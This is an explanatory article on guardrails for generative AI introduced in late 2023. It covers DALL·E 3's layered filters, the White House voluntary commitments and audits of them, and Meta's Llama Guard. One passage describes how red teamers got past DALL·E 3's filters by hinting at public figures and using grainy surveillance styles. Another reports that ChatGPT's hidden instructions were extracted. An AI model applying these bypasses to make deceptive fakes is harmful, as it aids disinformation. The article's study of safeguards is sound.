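# Guardrails on generative AI introduced by companies and governments in late 2023

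## What was a guardrail on generative AI, and why did so many appear in late 2023?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt, usually an instruction in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on such a model, as do image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. A guardrail is any technical or institutional measure meant to limit what a generative model produces or what people use it for. The term is used loosely for measures as different as a list of forbidden names inside an image generator, a company's promise to a president and a national law. Between July and December 2023, companies and governments in North America, Europe and Asia introduced dozens of guardrails.

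### How a model gets its behaviour

A generative model computes its output from the input and a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from answers written in advance. The weights are set during training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The number of arithmetic operations involved is called training compute. Some rules use it as a sign of a model's power because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

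Because the training data are so broad, the same model can summarise a contract, write code or chat. Such a model is called a general-purpose model or a foundation model. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now.

Pre-training on text produces something good at continuing a document, which is not yet something useful or safe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put the difficulty plainly. Predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". The researchers, then at OpenAI, started from the company's model GPT-3 and added a second phase, fine-tuning, in three steps:

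1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. GPT-3 produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted GPT-3's weights towards answers that scored well.

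Fine-tuning improved answers so much that contractors preferred those of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The gain on toxic language was smaller, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the model was prompted to be respectful, and Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. They also warned that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

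A chatbot's polite refusals come from this kind of fine-tuning. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, and an unusual wording, called a jailbreak, can sometimes get around it. Jailbreaks work because fine-tuning leaves in place much of what the model learned in pre-training.

### Five points of intervention, and one fake photograph

A guardrail can act on the training data, the fine-tuning, the prompts and outputs as they pass through the product, the decision to release the model, or what happens after release. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT in October 2023 for a realistic photograph of a well-known politician in handcuffs outside a courthouse. ChatGPT passed image requests to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's new image generator. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) helps trace this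 request through all five points.

Nothing at the first point, the training data, stops the photograph. OpenAI filtered out the most explicit images, meaning graphic sex and violence and some hate symbols, but left politicians in. An early version of DALL·E 3 could reliably draw public figures, and sometimes did so when the prompt asked only for "a famous pop-star". Removing politicians would presumably have meant removing much news photography. OpenAI's broad filters for sexual imagery had also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so the company loosened them and added narrower ones.

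The request then goes to ChatGPT, which ran on the language model GPT-4. ChatGPT writes the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives, but its fine-tuning can lead it to decline the request. OpenAI tested the finished system on 500 prompts from its trial users, selecting ones likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, a share known as its refusal rate. Some of those refusals may be due to OpenAI's standing instructions to the chatbot rather than fine-tuning, and the published figure does not separate the two. A high refusal rate is not good in itself, because some refusals are false refusals. In these, the model declines a request it should have answered, such as a teacher's request for a harmless cartoon of a president.

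If ChatGPT accepts the request, the third point is a set of filters before and after the image generator. A classifier, a model that sorts prompts or outputs into categories such as "violence" or "safe", checks the text. OpenAI also keeps blocklists, including one of public figures, and ChatGPT rewrites prompts to remove names. In one of OpenAI's examples, Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii became "a political leader" on a beach in Hawaii, so the user still gets a picture, but not of Kim. Another classifier then checks the finished image and can block it. In the 500-prompt test, these measures refused a further 29.0% of the prompts. About 0.7%, or three or four prompts, still produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one. On another 500 prompts, written by GPT-4 for the purpose, the share of images with public figures fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero.

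Those numbers are OpenAI's own, from prompts it selected, and people who are trying to get a picture behave differently. OpenAI also hired outsiders for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Red teamers got images of known public figures by hinting at who they were without naming them. Changing the style, for example to grainy security-camera footage, could also get past refusals and make an invented event more believable. Some of this testing came before the final safeguards were in place, but combining a hint with a grainy style still looks like the most promising way to get a picture of the politician in handcuffs.

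Conditions on release are the fourth point. OpenAI first gave DALL·E 3 to a small number of trial users, found public figures in about 3,500 of their images, and tightened the filters before the wider launch. It also did not release the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight image generator and run it without a chatbot, blocklist or output classifier. Stable Diffusion was already available in this form and had reached 10 million users in October 2022, according to Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*. Users whose requests ChatGPT refused could use it instead. Some developers later set capability thresholds for abilities more dangerous than forgery. These are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

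If the photograph gets out anyway, only the fifth point, the duties after release, still applies. Users could report unsafe images with a flag icon, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* explains, and a developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer can also make its images traceable with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in generated content that a detector can find, or with provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. In October 2023 OpenAI listed methods for tracing DALL·E 3's images as work still in progress, so a newspaper that received the fake could not count on either. Bengio and colleagues also note that people can forge or remove both.

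Stacking safeguards in this way is called defence-in-depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as a strategy developers were adopting to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. The DALL·E 3 figures show why, since each layer stopped requests that the previous one had let through. But the layers can fail together, because a prompt that hints at a politician without giving a name gets past the blocklist and leaves the rewriting step with no name to remove. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that developers could not fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things.

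### Who can take a guardrail away

The measures between the user and the photograph were all product safeguards, which OpenAI built into its own product and could loosen at any time. Many of the measures of late 2023 were product safeguards, the only kind of guardrail that acts directly on a prompt or a picture.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no specific legal penalty if broken. The best known are those that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the pledges did not settle who would audit the companies or hold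 them to account. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had also promised red teaming without saying how its results would affect the decision to release a model.

Governments also wrote voluntary guidelines for companies. Canada's code sets out measures that organisations "are encouraged to apply", according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a code that the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes as "voluntary guidance". Britain published a list of safety practices for frontier developers, which a note in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes as a point of reference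 and not policy that anyone must enforce.

Binding rules have the force of law, and China had some by August 2023. The closest US equivalent was the executive order of 30 October, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. While a company's blocklist may well stay in place through several changes of government, binding rules can be short-lived. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

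### What set off the rush

Most official accounts begin with ChatGPT. Its launch led to growing international concern and an "urgent need for guardrails", according to the Government of Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a briefing note for ministers. Image generators spread at about the same time, and Midjourney alone had attracted 15 million users by Platformer's count. For the first time, large numbers of people could produce convincing text and pictures at almost no cost.

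The United States and several other large democracies were due to vote in 2024, and fakes like the one of the handcuffed politician were easy to imagine. O'Brien and Miller described public concern about tools that could trick people and spread disinformation. Ee and O'Brien wrote that senior American cybersecurity officials worried that hostile actors would use future models to interfere with elections or plan cyberattacks.

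Researchers had meanwhile given more drastic warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Some laboratory evidence supported the worry about weapons. The think tank CNAS (2023) cited researchers who had repurposed a generative drug-discovery tool to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. The tool was specialised, and listing molecules is much easier than making a weapon, but the example made it hard to treat misuse as only a problem of fake pictures.

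Legislation could not keep up with this. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and Congress had no bill close to passing. Governments could get promises from companies more quickly. In May 2023 the American president and vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the G7 began a process at its Hiroshima summit "to promote guardrails", according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). By September, when eight more companies signed up, the White House was calling the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies had their own reasons to take part. Several of their executives had asked for regulation, and some smaller competitors suspected that costly rules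 would suit the firms already ahead.

The main measures, in order of date:

| Date (2023) | Measure | Issued by | Binding? | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | First White House commitments | Seven companies, with the White House | No | Mainly generative models beyond the frontier of the day |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No | Frontier models |
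| 15 August | Interim measures on generative AI take effect | Chinese regulators | Yes | Services open to the public in mainland China |
| 29 August | SynthID watermark | Google DeepMind | No | Images from Google's generator Imagen |
| 12 September | Second White House commitments | Eight more companies, with the White House | No | The signatories' AI systems |
| 19 September | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | No | Anthropic's own frontier models |
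| 27 September | Voluntary code of conduct | Government of Canada | No | Advanced generative AI systems |
| 3 October | DALL·E 3 safeguards and system card | OpenAI | No | DALL·E 3 |
| 11 October | Draft security requirements, with refusal tests | A Chinese standards committee | Not yet | Public generative AI services in China |
| 27 October | Company safety policies | Six companies, at the request of the UK Government | No | Frontier models |
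| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Yes, in part | Federal agencies and developers of the most powerful models |
| 30 October | International code of conduct | G7 | No | The most advanced AI systems |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No | Chiefly frontier AI |
| 7 December | Llama Guard, a classifier | Meta | No | Any chatbot whose developer installs it |
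| 8 December | Political agreement on the AI Act | EU Parliament and Council | Not yet | AI systems in the EU, including general-purpose models |
| 18 December | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | No | OpenAI's own frontier models |

Only two of the sixteen, the Chinese measures and parts of the American order, had legal force at the time. Diplomacy, as well as alarm, probably helps explain why so many appeared around the end of October. Britain had called a summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November and had asked the companies in September to publish their policies. The American order and the G7 code appeared on the same day, two days before the delegates arrived.

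## What did fifteen companies promise the White House, and did they keep the promises?

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about developing and releasing generative AI. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined them in July 2024. The biggest developers seem to have done much of what they promised, and most of the others rather less, but outsiders can't tell very much because the text is only about three pages long and nobody had the job of checking.

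### The eight promises

The most detailed promise is to have both staff and independent experts red-team every major new model. Under the July text from the White House, testers should check whether the model could make it easier to develop, obtain or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help someone find and exploit holes in software, or copy itself. They should also check whether it discriminates and what it could do with access to tools and other systems, including physical machinery. The list doesn't include loss of control, the fear that people might become unable to stop or correct an AI system, but self-replication and tool use are closely related.

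An outsider can check whether a company tested for everything on the list, since the companies also promised to publish their procedures. It is harder to judge whether a company tested enough, because the text sets no minimum number of hours or testers and no result that would count as a failure. Ee and O'Brien also noticed that outside experts might get only an early version of a model, which the company could keep changing until release.

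The companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. But they firmly committed only to setting up or joining a forum that "can facilitate" this sharing, so a company that joins one and shares nothing has arguably kept its promise.

Two promises deal with security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters, and Ee and O'Brien cite warnings from American officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, that adversaries such as China might try to steal them. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by limiting access to staff who need it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights in a secure environment. These measures are specific, but they take place out of public view. They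 also no longer matter once a company publishes its weights, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models, and the text of the promises doesn't cover how to decide whether to publish.

The other security promise is to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company can offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security holes. It is easy to check that a scheme exists. The text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness worth reporting but doesn't specify what a scheme must cover, and companies used that leeway.

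In the fifth promise, which concerns deception, the companies agreed to develop watermarks, provenance metadata or both for the sound and pictures that their systems generate. They also agreed to develop a tool for checking whether their systems made a file. The mark must identify the service or the model but need not identify the user. The promise exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content that is easy to tell from reality.

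The White House announcement described the promise broadly as helping users know when content is AI-generated, but the full text limits it to sound and pictures. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs should therefore carry a mark, while a thousand fake letters to newspapers about the same arrest need not. Ee and O'Brien thought that this left a gap for disinformation campaigns. Watermarking text is technically difficult, but they could not tell whether that was why the companies left it out. The promise also has no deadline. It applies to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, so a company could take years to develop one without breaking the promise.

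The promise to publish a report on each significant new model is the easiest to check. The report should cover the safety tests, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible.

Hardly anyone could check the promise on societal risks. The companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. A company could arguably keep this promise by hiring one person. The last promise is to support work on AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help people learn about the technology. That may be worthwhile, but it isn't a guardrail, because it doesn't limit what the companies can do.

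### Which models the promises covered

Five of the promises (red teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models or systems "within scope", which in July meant generative models that were "overall more powerful" than anything already released. The White House gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL·E 2 as examples of the existing frontier. These models were out of scope, so in these five areas the companies had promised nothing about the products people were using that summer, though they may have been testing them anyway.

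On any ordinary reading, the promise to publish reports covered DALL·E 3, which came out that October, and OpenAI published one. The watermarking promise did not yet apply, because it takes effect only once a company has ways to trace its images, and OpenAI was still developing them.

Few of the companies that signed in September were likely to beat GPT-4 soon, so the July threshold would have required little of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model. Suppose that Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, had released a model in late 2023 that was clearly better than its previous best but weaker than GPT-4. Cohere would have had to do the red teaming and the report under the September wording, but not under the July wording. The change would have made almost no difference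 for OpenAI, whose best model was already about as good as any. The September text does not mention the July signatories, so it is unclear whether the new threshold applied to them too.

The newer line also has gaps. A company can release any number of models that are smaller and cheaper than its best one without having to test or report on them, even though they may well reach more users. The line also doesn't define how to measure "overall more powerful". Either wording would have excluded the specialised drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to propose chemical weapons, since it was hardly more powerful overall than a chatbot.

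In September the White House widened the scope but loosened some of the duties. Testers now had to look at the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red teaming had to be consistent with privacy law and the companies' contracts. The relevance condition is reasonable for a firm like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but it also lets a company decide that a test is irrelevant without running it.

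### What outsiders found

Journalists made the first checks. In July 2024, a year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described the companies' compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the promises but often did so weakly. The clearest example was bounties, which were meant to uncover problems with the companies' models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their schemes, and OpenAI excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the promises mention it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. OpenAI reportedly compressed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, which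 may still have been enough to keep its promise because the text sets no minimum.

*MIT Technology Review* carried out its own check that month. It found that companies were doing more red teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the promises themselves had changed, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*

The companies' own accounts were more positive. Miller (2024) reports in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that all of the first seven signatories except Inflection described in detail what they had done, and all said they tested new systems internally and externally before release. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Miller noticed that none of the updates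 used the word "audit".

The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, on each one. A company generally got a point only if the researchers found public evidence from the company itself, dated no later than 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the promises.

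OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53% in the table of scores and 52% in the abstract. It varied a good deal from promise to promise:

| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing with the government |
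| Security of weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Many companies passed by default because they made neither |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
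| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The results on public reports conflict with Buchanan's praise. He was right that companies publish something with each major system, but they often leave out the part meant to inform the public about danger. The watermarking score also overstates the companies' performance, because it includes some that didn't make audio or images. The average among those that did was 84%, still the best result in the table.

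The two average scores for model weights differ because of Palantir. The researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models and gave it full marks by default in the detailed table, which makes the average 23%, with ten companies at zero. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, which is the result if Palantir gets no marks. On either count, the highest score among companies that did build frontier models was 67%, shared by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

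The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against about 40% for the other ten companies. The July signatories also did better than the September ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the business of the first group better. That seems right, because a company that mostly sells software built on other people's models has few weights to guard and little to red-team.

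All of these scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be quite different from what they did. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because nothing showed that they covered the kinds of risk in the text. Anthropic lost a point on access to weights because its policy described access controls without mentioning weights. A score can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reports required the companies to publish much, and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

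Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, but reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they publish, because the companies made the promises in public and had also spoken in favor of transparency. A company can raise its score by publishing more. The researchers also note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests the others could reveal more without endangering their security.

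This reply is more convincing for some promises than for others. A bounty attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it, so the 34% for rewards is probably close to a measure of conduct. Even so, a weak scheme can earn a point. OpenAI got full marks for rewards a few months after Stein-Perlman's criticism, so either its scheme had improved or the indicators were too coarse to catch the problem. The figure for weights is much harder to interpret, and it doesn't show that ten or eleven companies left their most valuable files unguarded.

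The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies would have red-teamed their models before release anyway. To find out what changed, someone would have had to record what each company was doing in June 2023, before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months, listing what they did for each promise and whether it was new.

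### The argument over voluntary promises

The main advantage of voluntary promises is their speed. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) says they provide "some measure of accountability" while a legislature works on binding rules, and a possible framework for later rules. They are also flexible. Nobody in 2023 knew how best to red-team a frontier model, and a law that required one method might have required the wrong one. Under a promise, companies can try different methods, and lawmakers can see them in use before writing any into law. Wang and colleagues add that a company can follow the same practices in several countries whose legal systems differ. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might also calm fears that competitors who shared safety information would break antitrust law.

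Those who defended the promises in this way mostly saw them as temporary. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The administration agreed, and said in the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. The order came three months later and expanded on the promises. The legislation was slower, and in November 2024 Miller wrote that there was still no US law specifically regulating AI.

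The most serious objection is that companies will keep voluntary safeguards only while doing so loses them little business to less careful competitors. David Evan Harris (2024), who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, gave a Senate committee an example from social media. The company voluntarily cut back on viral videos in 2018, TikTok took up the audience, and Facebook and Instagram now compete for it with much the same kind of video. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an article from 2026, describes a vicious cycle in which looser promises speed up development, which leads to still looser promises. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the same committee that she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

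Some people in the industry agreed with part of this. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in late 2024 that powerful systems would need mandatory safety tests within a year or so. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

Another objection is that promises can do harm by looking like action. If a company announces that it follows the White House's rules, the public and Congress may relax even if the company has done nothing. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the promises would help bring about regulation or block it. The order suggests that they helped somewhat, but it is much harder to know whether Congress would have acted faster without them.

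The scores suggest that a promise is enough mainly when it suits the company to keep it, which is also when a government needs the promise least. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also served as advertising. Far fewer published the results of tests that might have embarrassed them. Model weights are an exception. Companies have every commercial reason to guard them, yet the score for doing so is the lowest of all, at least partly because companies keep their security measures secret.

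### What is left of them in 2026

The promises have no end date. They were to last until regulation replaced them, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the promises, since the companies had made them before the order existed. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists both rounds as "adopted" in its entry *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

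The companies have since handled the promises in different ways. In a document that the Brennan Center (2025) published in February 2025, Amazon wrote that it continued to invest in AI safety and security in line with them. At about the same time, Anthropic removed the 2023 promises from its website, and the watchdog group the Midas Project discovered the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Later that year, a study by Wang and colleagues cited Anthropic's page as a good example of how to report on promises.

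Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, links the company's practices to the G7 code, pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit and later White House promises on sexual images, but not to the 2023 promises. The page still lists most of the practices promised in 2023, including red teaming by outsiders, bug bounties, a report with each new family of models and membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

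Some of this is now required by law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It covers dangerous capabilities, the protection of weights and the response to safety incidents, so it overlaps with the first and third promises of 2023. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be even where the law does not require it.

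## How did image generators and chatbots decide which requests to block?

Under the White House promises, each company decided what its products should refuse. In late 2023 a company could keep a list of forbidden words and names, train a classifier on examples, or write its policy in ordinary language and have a model apply it. DALL·E 3 used all three methods. Meta's Llama Guard and Amazon's Guardrails for Bedrock relied more on written policies, and by 2026 OpenAI's filters had also come to rely more on them.

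### DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT

In October 2023, OpenAI's safeguards for DALL·E 3 mainly targeted sexual, violent and hateful images, pictures of public figures, and imitations of living artists. OpenAI also wanted to correct a bias in early versions of the model, which mostly drew people as white, young and female when the prompt did not describe them. It used several layers of safeguards, which worked differently for each target.

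A blocklist of public figures' names catches only the spellings that somebody thought to include, so ChatGPT apparently had written instructions as well. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces them. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but ChatGPT gave the same version to different accounts that asked for it. Under these instructions, ChatGPT had to remove even misspelled names, such as "Barake Obema", and write "politician" instead of "president", because the title could identify the person. It had to make these changes without telling the user, even if the user asked it not to change the prompt.

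OpenAI announced that DALL·E 3 would decline requests for the style of a living artist, but these instructions were stricter. They ruled out any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, including Picasso and Frida Kahlo, but allowed Van Gogh. ChatGPT had to replace a forbidden name with three adjectives for the style, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium. The picture presumably still showed some of the artist's style.

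Sexual content needed another method, because a harmless prompt could produce a suggestive image. An early version of OpenAI's image generator sometimes did this when the prompt described a person enjoying a picnic in a park. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to check the finished image. The company first labelled the training images automatically according to whether their prompts were safe, but some labels were wrong because unsafe prompts could still produce safe images. Checking every image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft image-analysis tool. It checked only a sample of 1,024 images by hand, to decide which of the tool's scores should count as sexual.

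The classifier still missed images in which only a small area was offensive, so OpenAI made new training examples by pasting part of a sexual image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into harmless images, because otherwise the classifier might have learned to detect pasting instead of nudity.

| What OpenAI measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images caught, in a test set from the trial | 73.5% | 93.9% |
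| Sexual images caught, among 64 hard cases | 1.6% | 78.1% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged as sexual | 22.3% | 10.4% |
| Composite score for describing people in varied ways | 60.8 | 64.0 |

The classifier wrongly flagged fewer images while still catching about 88% of the sexual images in the same test, so it had become more accurate, not just more lenient. Cleaning up the labels produced the largest single improvement. The finished classifier still flagged about one in ten of the harmless images in that test.

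When the classifier flagged an image, DALL·E 3 could run the prompt again instead of refusing, using the classifier to steer the new image away from the flagged content. On prompts OpenAI chose because they tended to produce suggestive images by accident, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate.

To counter the bias in how DALL·E 3 drew people, OpenAI had ChatGPT add gender and ethnic descent to prompts that left them out. The score for this rose only slightly. A second model that rewrote the prompts again would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without one because of its effect on speed and user experience. The rewriting could also add people the user had not asked for. In one example, ChatGPT put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the citizens of a kingdom of potatoes. A refusal rate would not count this error because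 the request was not refused.

### Llama Guard

OpenAI's safeguards protected only OpenAI's products, but in December 2023 Meta released a text classifier that any developer could download and use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain that they built the classifier because existing moderation tools each enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished a user's request from a chatbot's answer.

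Llama Guard is a language model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Each time it runs, its input includes a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that apply. The probability of that first word also serves as a score. If a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, Llama Guard should classify the question as safe and the answer as criminal planning.

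Meta's list had six categories, and its dataset covered them very unevenly:

| Category | What counts as unsafe | Prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Encouraging or helping violence, slurs, calls for discrimination | 1,750 |
| Sexual content | Explicit text, or encouragement to engage in sex acts | 283 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Help with illegally getting, making or using weapons | 166 |
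| Regulated or controlled substances | Help with illegally making, supplying or using drugs, alcohol or tobacco | 566 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging self-harm, or answering a person at risk without pointing to health resources | 89 |
| Criminal planning | Help with other crimes, such as arson or theft | 3,915 |

A further 7,228 prompts were safe. The prompts came from a collection published by Anthropic. One of Meta's models wrote the answers, including both cooperative responses and refusals, and Meta's red team labelled each prompt and answer. The researchers used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

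Meta's researchers wanted Llama Guard to follow whatever list of categories it received instead of memorising Meta's. In some training examples, they therefore deleted the category that the message violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A developer whose users have good reason to discuss drugs can remove or rewrite the drugs category without training a new model.

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity. Their measure combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. It covers every possible threshold for flagging a message, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

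| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's data, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's data, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The results on Meta's own data favour Llama Guard, because the other tools lacked some of Meta's categories, such as illegal weapons. OpenAI's data, 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's rules, are a fairer test of whether Llama Guard can apply another company's policy. Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's in its instructions raised its score only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples for each category raised it more, to 0.872, which beat OpenAI's tool.

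Every tool did much worse on ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 real exchanges between people and chatbots. Llama Guard scored highest, but its score was still rather poor. Fine-tuning improved the score, and Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the ToxicChat training data to do about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. The researchers did not guarantee Llama Guard's performance in languages other than English.

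### Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock

Companies use Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, to build applications on AI models. AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023) announced on 28 November that these companies could now set their own rules. The rules worked only for English text, but a company could apply the same ones to Amazon's Titan, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and other models, in addition to any safeguards the models already had.

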